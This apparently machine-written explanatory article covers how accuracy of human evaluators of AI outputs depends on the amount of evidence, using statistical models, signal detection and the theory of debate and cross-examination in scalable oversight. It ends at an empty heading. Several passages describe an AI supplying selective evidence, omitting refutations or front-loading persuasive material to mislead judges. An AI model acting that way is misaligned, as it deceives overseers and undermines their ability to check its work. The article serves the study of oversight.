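# How Much Evidence People Need to Judge AI Outputs

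## How accuracy can depend on the amount of evidence

An evaluator is a person who decides whether an AI model's output is correct or acceptable. AI developers need many such decisions to train their models, test them and monitor them in use. Along with the output, evaluators often see evidence such as an explanation the AI wrote, documents, quotations, a transcript of two AI models arguing, or critiques, which are statements, usually written by an AI, that point to a possible error. Reading evidence takes time, so anyone who designs a review process has to ask how much more evidence would improve accuracy.

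An evaluator might have to judge whether an AI model correctly answered a question about the plot of a short story that the evaluator has never read. Suppose the story is about 28,000 characters long, or some 5,000 words. Besides the question and answer, the evaluator might see nothing, one quotation, ten quotations, or the whole story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) used stories of this length and let each debater quote at most 250 characters per turn. One quotation of 250 characters covers 0.9% of the story, and ten cover 9%. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge doesn't help, and an evaluator who sees none of the text can only guess.

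### Four patterns

Accuracy is the share of an evaluator's verdicts that match the known right answer. It could depend on the amount of evidence in at least four ways. The figures below are invented to make these patterns easy to compare.

| Pattern | Accuracy with nothing | With half the story | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Plateau | 50% | 90% | 90% |
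| Threshold | 50% | 52% | 90% |
| Overload | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If accuracy rises steadily with the amount of evidence, each additional page improves it by about as much as the one before. There is then no natural place to stop, so the designer of a review process weighs the effort of reviewing another page against the harm a mistake would cause.

A plateau is a range in which more evidence no longer changes accuracy. If reviewers are as accurate after five minutes with a few quotations as after thirty minutes with the story, a reviewer with ten hours can check 120 answers instead of 20 with the same accuracy. Accuracy can also plateau at a low level, such as 65%. More of the same material won't improve it, so the designer needs a different kind of evidence or a more skilled evaluator.

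With a threshold, accuracy barely changes until the evidence reaches a certain amount, then rises sharply. This could happen when answering a question requires combining several scenes and no single scene helps. Providing some evidence but not enough is then the worst option, because it adds work and barely improves accuracy. If the threshold were just above ten quotations, a pilot study that tried one and then ten might well conclude that evidence does not help, and the designer would give up just before reaching the amount that works.

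Overload occurs when adding evidence lowers accuracy. The evidence still includes the sentence that settles the question, but an evaluator with limited time and memory loses track of it among the rest. If the evaluator ignores the extra evidence, accuracy levels off instead of falling. The remedy is to limit the amount of evidence or filter it, but the choice of filter matters a lot because whoever selects the evidence can also use it to mislead.

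### Measuring an evaluator's verdicts

An evaluator who gets 80 out of 100 verdicts right has an accuracy of 80%. When evaluators choose between two answers, one of them right, random guessing averages 50%, and someone guessing on 100 choices could easily score anywhere between 40% and 60%. When they judge single answers as right or wrong, the chance level is 50% only if the researcher includes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, an evaluator who accepts every answer without reading it scores 80%.

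Accuracy also doesn't show whether an evaluator errs mostly by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, while a strict evaluator accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If half the answers are right, both evaluators are 60% accurate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to measure discrimination, which is how well an evaluator tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, separately from any general leaning to accept or reject. The method converts each acceptance rate into a score on the standard normal curve. Discrimination, written d′, is the score for right answers minus the score for wrong ones. The leaning, written c, is minus half the sum of the two scores, so it is negative for people who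 tend to accept. Both evaluators have a d′ of 0.76, but c is −0.90 for the lenient one and +0.90 for the strict one.

If the AI is instead right 80% of the time, the lenient evaluator's accuracy rises to 78% and the strict one's falls to 42%, though neither has become better or worse at spotting errors. A long explanation could therefore raise accuracy merely by making people more willing to agree with the AI, as long as the AI is mostly right. That gain would disappear in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones where people need to catch the error.

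Confidence is the probability that an evaluator attaches to a judgment, as in "I am 80% sure that this answer is wrong". Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. An evaluator who says 80% on fifty occasions should be right on forty of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people for the probability that an AI's answer was correct and scored the replies by expected calibration error. This measure groups judgments into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct judgments in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more judgments. If an evaluator gives fifty verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then fifty at 60% and gets 30 right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the error is 0.10. An underconfident evaluator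 could have the same error, because the measure does not distinguish between confidence that is too high and confidence that is too low.

Confidence ratings offer a second way to measure discrimination. The measure is how often a randomly chosen correct AI answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If half the answers are correct, an evaluator who rates every answer "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

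Over-reliance is accepting an AI's wrong answer or argument that the evaluator would have rejected unaided, as when a reader has the right ending in mind but drops it for the AI's wrong one. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI help that is right, as when a reader keeps a wrong ending although the AI has quoted the true one. Not every definition of over-reliance requires that the evaluator would have rejected the answer unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. That is easier to measure, but it means blaming the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

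The stricter sense requires knowing something about what the evaluator would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes one method, which is to ask for an answer before the AI's advice and again after it. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, this method cannot show whether the person relied on the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, instead compared separate groups to see whether people with AI help did worse than people without it on the items the AI got wrong. This method doesn't require an early answer, but it gives only group averages and cannot identify which individuals the AI misled.

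### Debate, consultancy and scalable oversight

Much of the research on evidence for evaluators comes from work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight well, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

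An evaluator may lack the time or the knowledge to judge an output, and the amount of evidence matters in both cases. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on time. It argues that people will probably need to oversee a great many AI actions, so the quality of oversight should be measured against the human time it takes. On that view, it would be very good news if accuracy leveled off after a small amount of evidence. It would be bad news if evaluators needed a lot of evidence before they could judge accurately, even if all of them could eventually get through it.

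The usual experiment needs an evaluator who knows less than the AI and a researcher who knows the answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a person who reads AI-written code and cannot tell whether it will run. There is a correct verdict, because the code either runs or doesn't, but the evaluator has no direct access to it. Michael and colleagues created the same gap with a reading test, choosing questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The people with unlimited time supplied the answer key, and the evaluator never saw the full text.

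Even so, this sort of answer key has flaws. The debaters rated the marked answers and thought some were arguable or plainly wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that a judge could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. If accuracy leveled off near that figure, the reason would be the questions more than the judges.

In a debate, two experts or AI models argue for opposing answers before an evaluator, called the judge, who knows less than they do. Each exchange of speeches is a round. Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give an honest debater the advantage even against a competent opponent. Michael and colleagues ran a version with human debaters, who wrote opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. Each speech could hold 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story.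 The judge stated a probability for each answer on every turn.

In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single expert argues for one answer. In this experiment that answer was wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 50%. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, which made the limits per round equal in both conditions. Otherwise, a debate would offer twice as much text per round, and any advantage of debate might come from the extra reading. With equal limits, the main difference between the conditions is the presence of an opponent.

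### What would show a threshold

If a researcher tests people only with no evidence and with the whole story, and accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the results don't show how accuracy changes in between. It could rise steadily, level off early, or stay low until people have seen most of the story. Any experiment with only two settings has this limit. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, measuring a simple curve takes at least three settings.

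The middle amount has to be well chosen, though. The story holds about 110 quotations' worth of text. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 50% to 90%, ten quotations would raise it to only about 54%, which an experiment of ordinary size couldn't distinguish from the flat stretch before a threshold. Half the story would be a far better choice. Even then, three amounts can only show that the line bends. To tell where accuracy jumps, or whether it gradually steepens instead, the researcher needs several amounts on either side of the possible jump.

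Averages can also hide a threshold. If each evaluator's accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% at a particular amount of evidence, and those amounts are spread evenly between nothing and the whole story, the group average rises in a straight line even though no individual improves steadily. Drug research has a similar problem. A guideline on doses from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that the idea of a minimum effective dose does not adequately account for differences between individuals. Experimenters can address this problem in evaluator studies by giving each person several different amounts of evidence, on different questions, and analyzing each person's results separately.

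To test whether the amount of evidence affects accuracy, researchers need to assign that amount at random. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge chose when to stop and lost a few points for each further round. Judges who are still unsure are more likely to continue, so long debates will tend to be the hard ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Confirmation Bias*, which reanalysed conversations in which people questioned an AI model about exam questions. Conversations that ended in a wrong answer had run longer, at 5.6 turns on average against 4.5. This may be because people talked longer about questions they found hard, rather than because longer conversations overloaded them. Someone who already knows the answer hardly needs a conversation, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they could and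 deferred to the model when they could not.

Random assignment evens out question difficulty on average, but a careful design can balance it more closely. Steyvers and colleagues prepared explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty, and showed every question about equally often in each of the nine versions, so easy questions could not be concentrated among the long explanations. No participant saw the same question twice, so nobody carried an answer over between versions.

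The amount of evidence is harder to separate from its kind. The shortest version in that experiment had a median of nine words and said only how sure the model was, while the short explanations ran to a few dozen words and gave a reason. Going from the shortest version to the short one therefore adds both length and a first reason, and only going from short to long comes close to changing the amount alone. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the groups differed more clearly in the kind of evidence they saw. Some saw search results, others also saw selected quotations, and others saw the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its stated confidence. A large amount of evidence may not help if it is the wrong kind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervised AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

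Shuffling the order of the evidence helps show whether its amount affects accuracy. Suppose that one of ten quotations settles the question and always comes last. Accuracy stays flat through nine quotations and jumps at the tenth, which looks like a threshold but is the effect of a single quotation. If the researcher shuffles the order for each evaluator, the decisive quotation is equally likely to appear in any position, and accuracy across evaluators rises steadily. A jump that remained after shuffling would be much better evidence that the amount itself matters.

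Accuracy can also rise sharply at a certain level of skill, however it changes with the amount of evidence. For example, ten pages of program code may be decisive for someone who can read code but useless to someone who can't. A researcher can separate the effects of skill and evidence by first measuring each evaluator's unaided accuracy, then showing every amount of evidence to both weak and strong evaluators. All the amounts should be tested over the same period, because people improve with practice. The unaided accuracy of the pool that Jain and colleagues drew on rose from 75.1% in the first wave of their study to 82.7% in the last. If they had shown little evidence early and a lot late, the improvement from practice would have looked like an effect of evidence.

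## Statistical models of plateaus, thresholds and overload

Each of the four patterns follows from simple assumptions about what a piece of evidence contributes and how much evidence a person can use. In the models below, an evaluator accepts or rejects an AI's answer. We start by assuming that half of the answers are right, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Independent and overlapping clues

Suppose the evaluator gives each piece of evidence a score, where high scores favor accepting the answer and low scores favor rejecting it. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on d/2 for right answers and −d/2 for wrong ones. The evaluator adds up n scores and accepts the answer if the total is above zero. Each new score moves the average totals for right and wrong answers further apart by d, but the standard deviation of the total grows only as √n, because independent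 errors partly cancel. Discrimination, the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, is therefore d√n. Accuracy is Φ(d√n/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

With d = 0.5, one clue gives 60% accuracy, four give 69%, sixteen give 84% and sixty-four give 98%. The first clue adds 10 points, while clues 17 to 64 add about 0.3 points each on average. Each clue adds less than the one before, and the curve flattens only as accuracy nears 100%.

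People come close to this model in some simple listening tasks. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues played tones in background noise and let listeners hear each one several times. When the noise differed between hearings, discrimination grew with the square root of the number of hearings, as the model predicts. Hussain and Bennett (2026), in *Signal detection under multiple observations*, found that discrimination followed the square-root rule for striped patterns but fell short of it for irregular textures. When people did not know beforehand which striped pattern to look for, a second look at the same one helped more than the rule predicts, presumably because they also learned from the first look what to look for. People might likewise learn from one document what to look for in the next. But neither experiment involved reading, and readers must work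 out what a passage implies before they can use it as a clue.

Pieces of evidence often contain the same errors. For example, five critiques by the same AI model may all rest on one misreading of the output. If each piece has an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two pieces have correlation ρ, the average of n pieces has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with 1/n if the pieces were independent. The n pieces are then equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

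| Clues | Accuracy if independent | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 | Accuracy if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 2.5 | 65% |
| 16 | 84% | 4 | 69% |
| 64 | 98% | 4.7 | 71% |

With ρ = 0.2, any number of clues is worth at most five independent ones, so accuracy never passes about 71%. An evaluator who overlooks the overlap will also be overconfident. With sixteen such clues, they will expect to be right 84% of the time but will be right 69% of the time. The operations research paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* finds more generally that when sources overlap, the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly, and their combined value can level off well below that of perfect information.

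Rereading is an extreme case of overlap. Swets and colleagues also ran a version in which listeners heard the same noise every time. Repetition could then average out only the listener's internal noise, which Swets and colleagues estimated to be about as large as the noise in the recording. If the two have equal variance, ρ is 0.5, and any number of repeats gives at most as much information as two hearings with independent noise. Similarly, rereading a document can help someone correct their own reading mistakes, but not mistakes in the document.

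Measured correlations between AI models are higher than the 0.2 in the table. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent voters. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 model configurations are worth about 2.6 independent votes, and *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations among 13 models that imply a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Critiques differ from votes, but critiques from several similar models probably overlap a lot too.

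At such a plateau, adding a clue with different errors helps more than adding more clues of the same sort. In the example with ρ = 0.2, one clue with unrelated errors raises the 71% ceiling to 73%, which no number of further overlapping clues can do. But clues from different sources can still share errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families.

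### Arguments with several steps

Clues add up, so each one helps a little, but a single step of a proof is less useful on its own. Suppose an AI's argument has five steps, the evaluator follows each one independently with probability q, and an evaluator who misses any step has to guess. The evaluator follows all five steps with probability q⁵ and is right in all of those cases and half of the rest, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5q⁵.

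| Chance of following each step (q) | Accuracy, one-step argument | Accuracy, five-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 95% |

With five steps, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 2 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 13. This is a fairly gradual threshold in the evaluator's skill. In a pilot study with people at q = 0.6, the argument would appear almost useless, even though it would bring a specialist at q = 0.98 to 95%. Longer arguments require more skill. With twenty steps, an evaluator at q = 0.9 reaches only 56%, and one at q = 0.98 reaches 83%.

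By the same argument, accuracy has a threshold in the amount of evidence if the evaluator receives the evidence one step at a time. For an evaluator who follows every step, accuracy stays at 50% through the first four steps and jumps to 100% with the fifth, the decisive step. For an evaluator with q = 0.9, it jumps from 50% to 80%.

Shuffling the steps would not remove this jump, because a gap remains until the evaluator has all five. If the evaluator sees a random selection from ten pages and only one page is decisive, accuracy rises steadily by 5 percentage points per page. If the evaluator needs five particular pages, accuracy is 54% with seven pages, 75% with nine and 100% with all ten.

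Real evaluators often learn something from half an argument, which would make the threshold less sharp. They can also misread a step without noticing and, instead of guessing, follow the argument to a confident wrong verdict, so accuracy could fall below 50%. The model also assumes that the evaluator must check every step. Theoretical work on debate examines whether an opponent could instead direct the judge to the one faulty step. If so, the one-step column would be the better estimate of accuracy.

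### More than an evaluator can read

Suppose now that one document settles the question and the evaluator has time to read only three, chosen at random. If there are three documents, the evaluator always reads the decisive one and accuracy is 100%. With n documents, the chance of reading it is 3/n. An evaluator who misses it has to guess and is right half the time, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/n. That is 75% with six documents, 65% with ten and 55% with thirty.

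Accuracy falls here only because someone had already put the decisive document among the first three. If the evaluator instead receives a random selection from a pool of thirty, accuracy reaches 55% with three documents and stays there. A larger selection is more likely to contain the decisive document, but the evaluator is less likely to pick it out, and beyond three documents these two effects cancel exactly. In this model, more documents cause overload only if the added ones are less useful than those already present and the evaluator can't tell which to read first. If a search tool ranked the documents well and the evaluator read from the top, the additions would not lower accuracy.

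An evaluator who reads all the evidence can still suffer from overload by weighing it badly. Suppose 48 worthless clues are mixed in with the sixteen independent clues that gave 84% accuracy. An evaluator who can tell which clues are worthless will ignore them and stay at 84%. But giving all 64 equal weight adds the noise of the 48 worthless clues to the total, and accuracy falls to 69%, the same as with only four good clues.

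These models leave out people's ways of coping, such as skimming or searching for a name, which should slow the fall. But they also leave out fatigue, and they treat the extra material as filler that only takes up time. A document that argues well for the wrong answer would do more damage than that.

### When the first clue is worth nothing

Free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, who can always ignore it, but it may not help either. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves that information has value only if it might rule out a choice that looked best beforehand.

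This matters for an evaluator who already favors accepting or rejecting. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer gives 80% accuracy. With d = 0.5, a single clue would justify rejecting only about one answer in 460. The table gives the accuracy of an evaluator who knows how often the AI is right and weighs independent clues perfectly.

| Clues | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
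|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 81.4% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| 64 | 97.7% | 98.3% |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the first clue adds about 0.02 points. Clues 5 to 16 add 0.6 points each on average, and clues 17 to 64 add 0.2. The same independent clues that gave diminishing returns to an undecided evaluator therefore produce a mild threshold for one with a strong leaning. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) derives this shape for a world with two possible states, where the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As information becomes more expensive in this model, demand drops suddenly to zero at some price instead of shrinking gradually to zero.

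The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it. The theorem covers a finite number of possible states of the world and a finite number of possible signals, and it measures the amount of information by an index that starts at zero. It needs two conditions:

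- The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the index leaves zero.
- The person's best choice also changes smoothly, starting from one choice that is best whatever the signal.

Under these conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If the person makes the same choice whatever the signal, slightly changing the signals adds no value. Slightly changing the choice adds none either, because the original choice was already the best one. If the information is worth anything, its marginal value must therefore rise at some point as the amount increases. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* concludes from this that information is worth acquiring only above a minimum scale.

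Two cases that could easily occur in review work break the theorem's conditions, and Chade and Schlee give a counterexample of each sort. In one, the evaluator is undecided between two equally good choices, so even a faint clue can break the tie. In the other, evidence is rare but conclusive. Suppose a test exposes a wrong answer with probability θ and never raises a false alarm. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy is 80% plus θ times 20%, so it rises as soon as θ exceeds zero.

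Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals. They concluded that it holds only under severe restrictions on how information can grow, but also that a general theorem of diminishing returns would probably be hard to find. The result depends heavily on how the amount of information is measured. If it is measured by the number of independent observations, signal strength grows with the square root of that number, so the first few observations separate the possibilities quickly. Several economic models avoid the zero marginal value in this way. Chade and Schlee also construct an example in which each independent observation is worth more than the last, but it relies on payoffs without an upper limit. Gains in accuracy must eventually shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

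*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) instead measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average. If someone selects the most useful evidence of each amount, the first small amount always has some value and further increases never add more than earlier ones did, but if someone selects the least useful evidence, small amounts are almost always worthless. For an evaluator who starts out 80% confident that an output is correct, a helpful selector could offer a small chance of a conclusive refutation, while an unhelpful one could offer faint hints that never change the verdict. When the AI under review supplies its own evidence, a threshold may therefore result from how the evidence was selected rather than from how hard the question is.

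A clue that has zero value for the verdict can still make stated confidence more accurate. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best choice varies smoothly with belief, as it does when people report a probability, the value of information grows roughly with the square of how far belief moves. For the evaluator who starts at 80%, one clue almost never changes the verdict, but it lowers the expected squared error of the stated probability from 0.160 to 0.154. An experiment that records only verdicts would miss this small effect, but one that records confidence could detect it.

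All these results assume that people weigh evidence correctly against what they already know. An evaluator who forgets that the AI is usually right and relies only on the first piece of evidence would drop from 80% to 60% accuracy.

### Reading time

People need time to use evidence, so their accuracy depends on how long they have as well as how much evidence they get. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren (1977), in *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics*, argued that researchers should measure accuracy at many response times and study the whole curve. In the usual curve, discrimination (d′) stays at zero during a delay, δ, then rises toward a ceiling, λ, quickly at first and more slowly later, at a rate set by β. After t minutes, where t is greater than δ, d′ = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))).

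Suppose that a full report has a delay of four minutes, a rate of 0.1 per minute and a ceiling of d′ = 2, while a summary has a delay of one minute, a rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1. If half the answers are right and the evaluator has no leaning, the two produce these accuracies:

| Minutes | Summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 67% |
| 30 | 69% | 82% |

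An experimenter who allowed five minutes would conclude that the longer text causes overload, while one who allowed thirty would conclude that more evidence helps. Both could be right about their own conditions. The ceiling also shows when more time stops helping. An evaluator with the summary gains nothing after ten minutes and needs different material to improve further.

The curve comes mostly from tasks that take a few seconds at most, such as recognizing a word. Reading a report takes much longer and mixes searching, understanding and checking, so three numbers may not be enough to describe it. The researcher also usually decides when people in these experiments must answer, whereas evaluators often decide for themselves when to stop.

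### When to stop

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator takes one clue at a time and updates the odds that the answer is right. The evaluator accepts the answer if the odds rise above an upper limit, rejects it if they fall below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another clue. The limits depend on the error rates the evaluator will tolerate.

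If half the answers are right and the clues are independent, each with d = 0.5, an evaluator who wants 84% accuracy can stop once either verdict is about 84% likely. This takes about 9 clues on average, compared with 16 if the number is fixed in advance. For 98% accuracy, the average is about 29 instead of 64. The saving comes from easy cases, in which the first few clues all point strongly the same way.

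People can benefit from choosing when to stop gathering evidence. In a second study, Swets and colleagues let listeners either answer or ask to hear the signal again. In a preliminary comparison, the listeners needed 30% fewer hearings than when the number was fixed, and made no more errors. They also adjusted sensibly when the penalty for another hearing or the strength of the signal changed. Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues faced a similar choice, since they lost points for every further round.

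A good stopping rule has to be based on the combined value of the next several clues. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the first clue adds 0.02 points, so an evaluator who considers only whether the next clue is worth reading would stop before reading any, even though 64 clues would raise accuracy to 98%.

Wald's test also requires the evaluator to know how strong each clue is. A listener can learn this from hundreds of similar tones, but a reviewer of unfamiliar arguments usually cannot. If the clues overlap and the evaluator treats them as independent, the odds move too fast and the evaluator stops too early, with too much confidence. The evaluator may also stop too early if an AI puts its most persuasive material first, accepting the answer before reaching the passage that refutes it.

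## How little of a debate a judge must read, in theory

An AI that supplies its own evidence can leave out evidence that refutes its answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out what is missing, so the judge may not have to search for it. Researchers have worked out how little of a debate a judge could read and still always reach the right verdict.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather, because each reply addresses only the previous point. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge's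 certainty is a poor signal to stop, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

All the possible points and replies form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. Suppose a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, each subclaim depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The tree then ends in a million small claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that, in general, checking all the claims at the ends of the tree takes qᵈ human judgments, where q is the number of subclaims per claim and d is the number of levels. In a debate, the opponent picks one subclaim to dispute at each level, and the judge checks only the small claim at the end of that path.

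One path can be enough because the opponent chooses it. If the main claim is false, at least one of its ten subclaims is false. An opponent who can recognize the false one will choose it, then do the same at the next level. If the main claim is true and the debater has broken it down correctly, the opponent has no false subclaim to choose. If only one of the million small claims were false, a random path would reach it about once in a million debates.

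Irving and colleagues also apply this to counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, and how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. The opponent picks that half, the debater splits it again, and after 40 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

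With perfect debaters, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because real AI models are not perfect debaters. The only experiment in their paper was a simple image task with a program as the judge.

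### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits, each a 0 or 1, that a judge must read. Both debaters know the input, such as a long file, and argue at any length over a yes-or-no question about it. The judge reads one bit at a time, from the input or the debate, and can use each bit to decide where to look next. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that lets the judge reach the right verdict on every possible input, as long as the honest debater argues well.

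A debate can limit how much the judge reads by following a single path through a tree. If the debaters take turns choosing between two branches and the tree ends in 2²⁰ (about a million) bits of the file, the judge reads 20 choices and one bit of the file. But some arguments are long chains in which each step depends on the one before, so a path could be as long as the whole argument.

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, deals with long chains. Suppose the question is whether a file of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of 1s. One debater, the writer, goes through the file and records after every bit whether the count so far is odd or even. If the final entry is wrong, there must be a first wrong entry, and it can't follow from the entry before it and the bit of the file at that point. The other debater, the challenger, gives the number of that step.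 The judge then reads:

- the step number, which takes 20 bits
- the previous entry, the bit of the file and the new entry, which take 3 bits

That makes 23 bits. If the new entry doesn't follow, the writer loses. If the writer has been honest, every entry follows, so the challenger loses whichever step it names. (A writer whose final entry contradicts its own answer also loses, because the challenger can point to that entry.)

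The general bound is log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of steps in the computation and each step combines two bits. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit to the judge's reading, so 2⁴⁰ steps need 43 bits. Even this count overstates the work for a person. In a computation of about a million (2²⁰) steps, 20 of the 23 bits are a single number, such as "step 734,201", and the person only has to judge whether one entry follows from two others.

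Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits of the debate, at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with a limited amount of advice supplied for each input length. To show that so few bits are enough, they have the writer set out every step of the judge's reasoning about the whole debate, and the challenger points to a false step. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look in a limited number of places, so the debate can be short and a table of moderate size can describe everything the judge might do.

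Ordinary debates of moderate length can't settle anything outside this class either, so in theory a judge who reads the entire transcript can't settle any more questions than one who reads O(log n) well-chosen bits.

The constant still makes some difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize their result as around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but their general bound is looser. It allows up to 63 bits for a computation with n³ steps on such an input, though nobody knows whether any such question needs that many. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Proving that even one NP question needs log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in the study of how many steps a computation must take.

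### The minimum amount of reading

For the odd-or-even question about an n-bit file, the judge must also read more than log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one place to look first, two possible places to look second, depending on what the first bit was, then four, and so on, which makes at most 2^ℓ − 1 places across all possible debates. Those places must include every bit of the file. If there were a bit that the judge would never read in any debate, changing it would change the right answer, but every sequence of moves by the debaters would still lead to the same verdict, so the judge would be wrong for one of the two files. With 2²⁰ bits in the file, 20 bits of reading cover at most 1,048,575 places, which is one too few. The judge therefore needs at least 21 bits, and cross-examination needs 23.

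The same argument applies to any question whose answer can depend on every bit of the input. The threshold it gives is for guaranteed correctness on every input, not for average accuracy. Suppose the question is whether all 2²⁰ bits are 1s. This answer also depends on every bit, so a judge who reads 20 bits can't guarantee a right verdict. But a judge who reads nothing and always answers "no" is wrong about only one possible file, the one with all 1s. Evaluators who rarely meet the hard cases can therefore be almost perfectly accurate while reading far fewer bits than the threshold.

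On the hard cases themselves, accuracy does have a sharp threshold. For each bit of the input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers, then construct a transcript that could occur with either. A judge who doesn't read that bit sees the same thing both times, so they get one of the two answers wrong. For an even mix of such cases, accuracy can't exceed 50% plus half the share of input bits that the judge might ever read. For an input of 2²⁰ bits, this gives the following limits.

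| Bits the judge reads | Highest possible accuracy on the hard cases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50.05% |
| 16 | 53% |
| 18 | 62.5% |
| 19 | 75% |
| 20 | just under 100% |

Each further bit the judge reads doubles the number of places the judge can reach, so nearly all the improvement comes from the last few bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who chooses places at random must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits to keep the error rate at or below one third on every input.

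An older result appears to contradict this. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes a proof by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that a judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate, however long the debate is. But that judge can also read the whole input, which isn't counted, and has some chance of accepting a false claim. So how much a judge must read depends on whether reading the input counts and whether occasional errors are acceptable.

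### When the debaters can't find the false step

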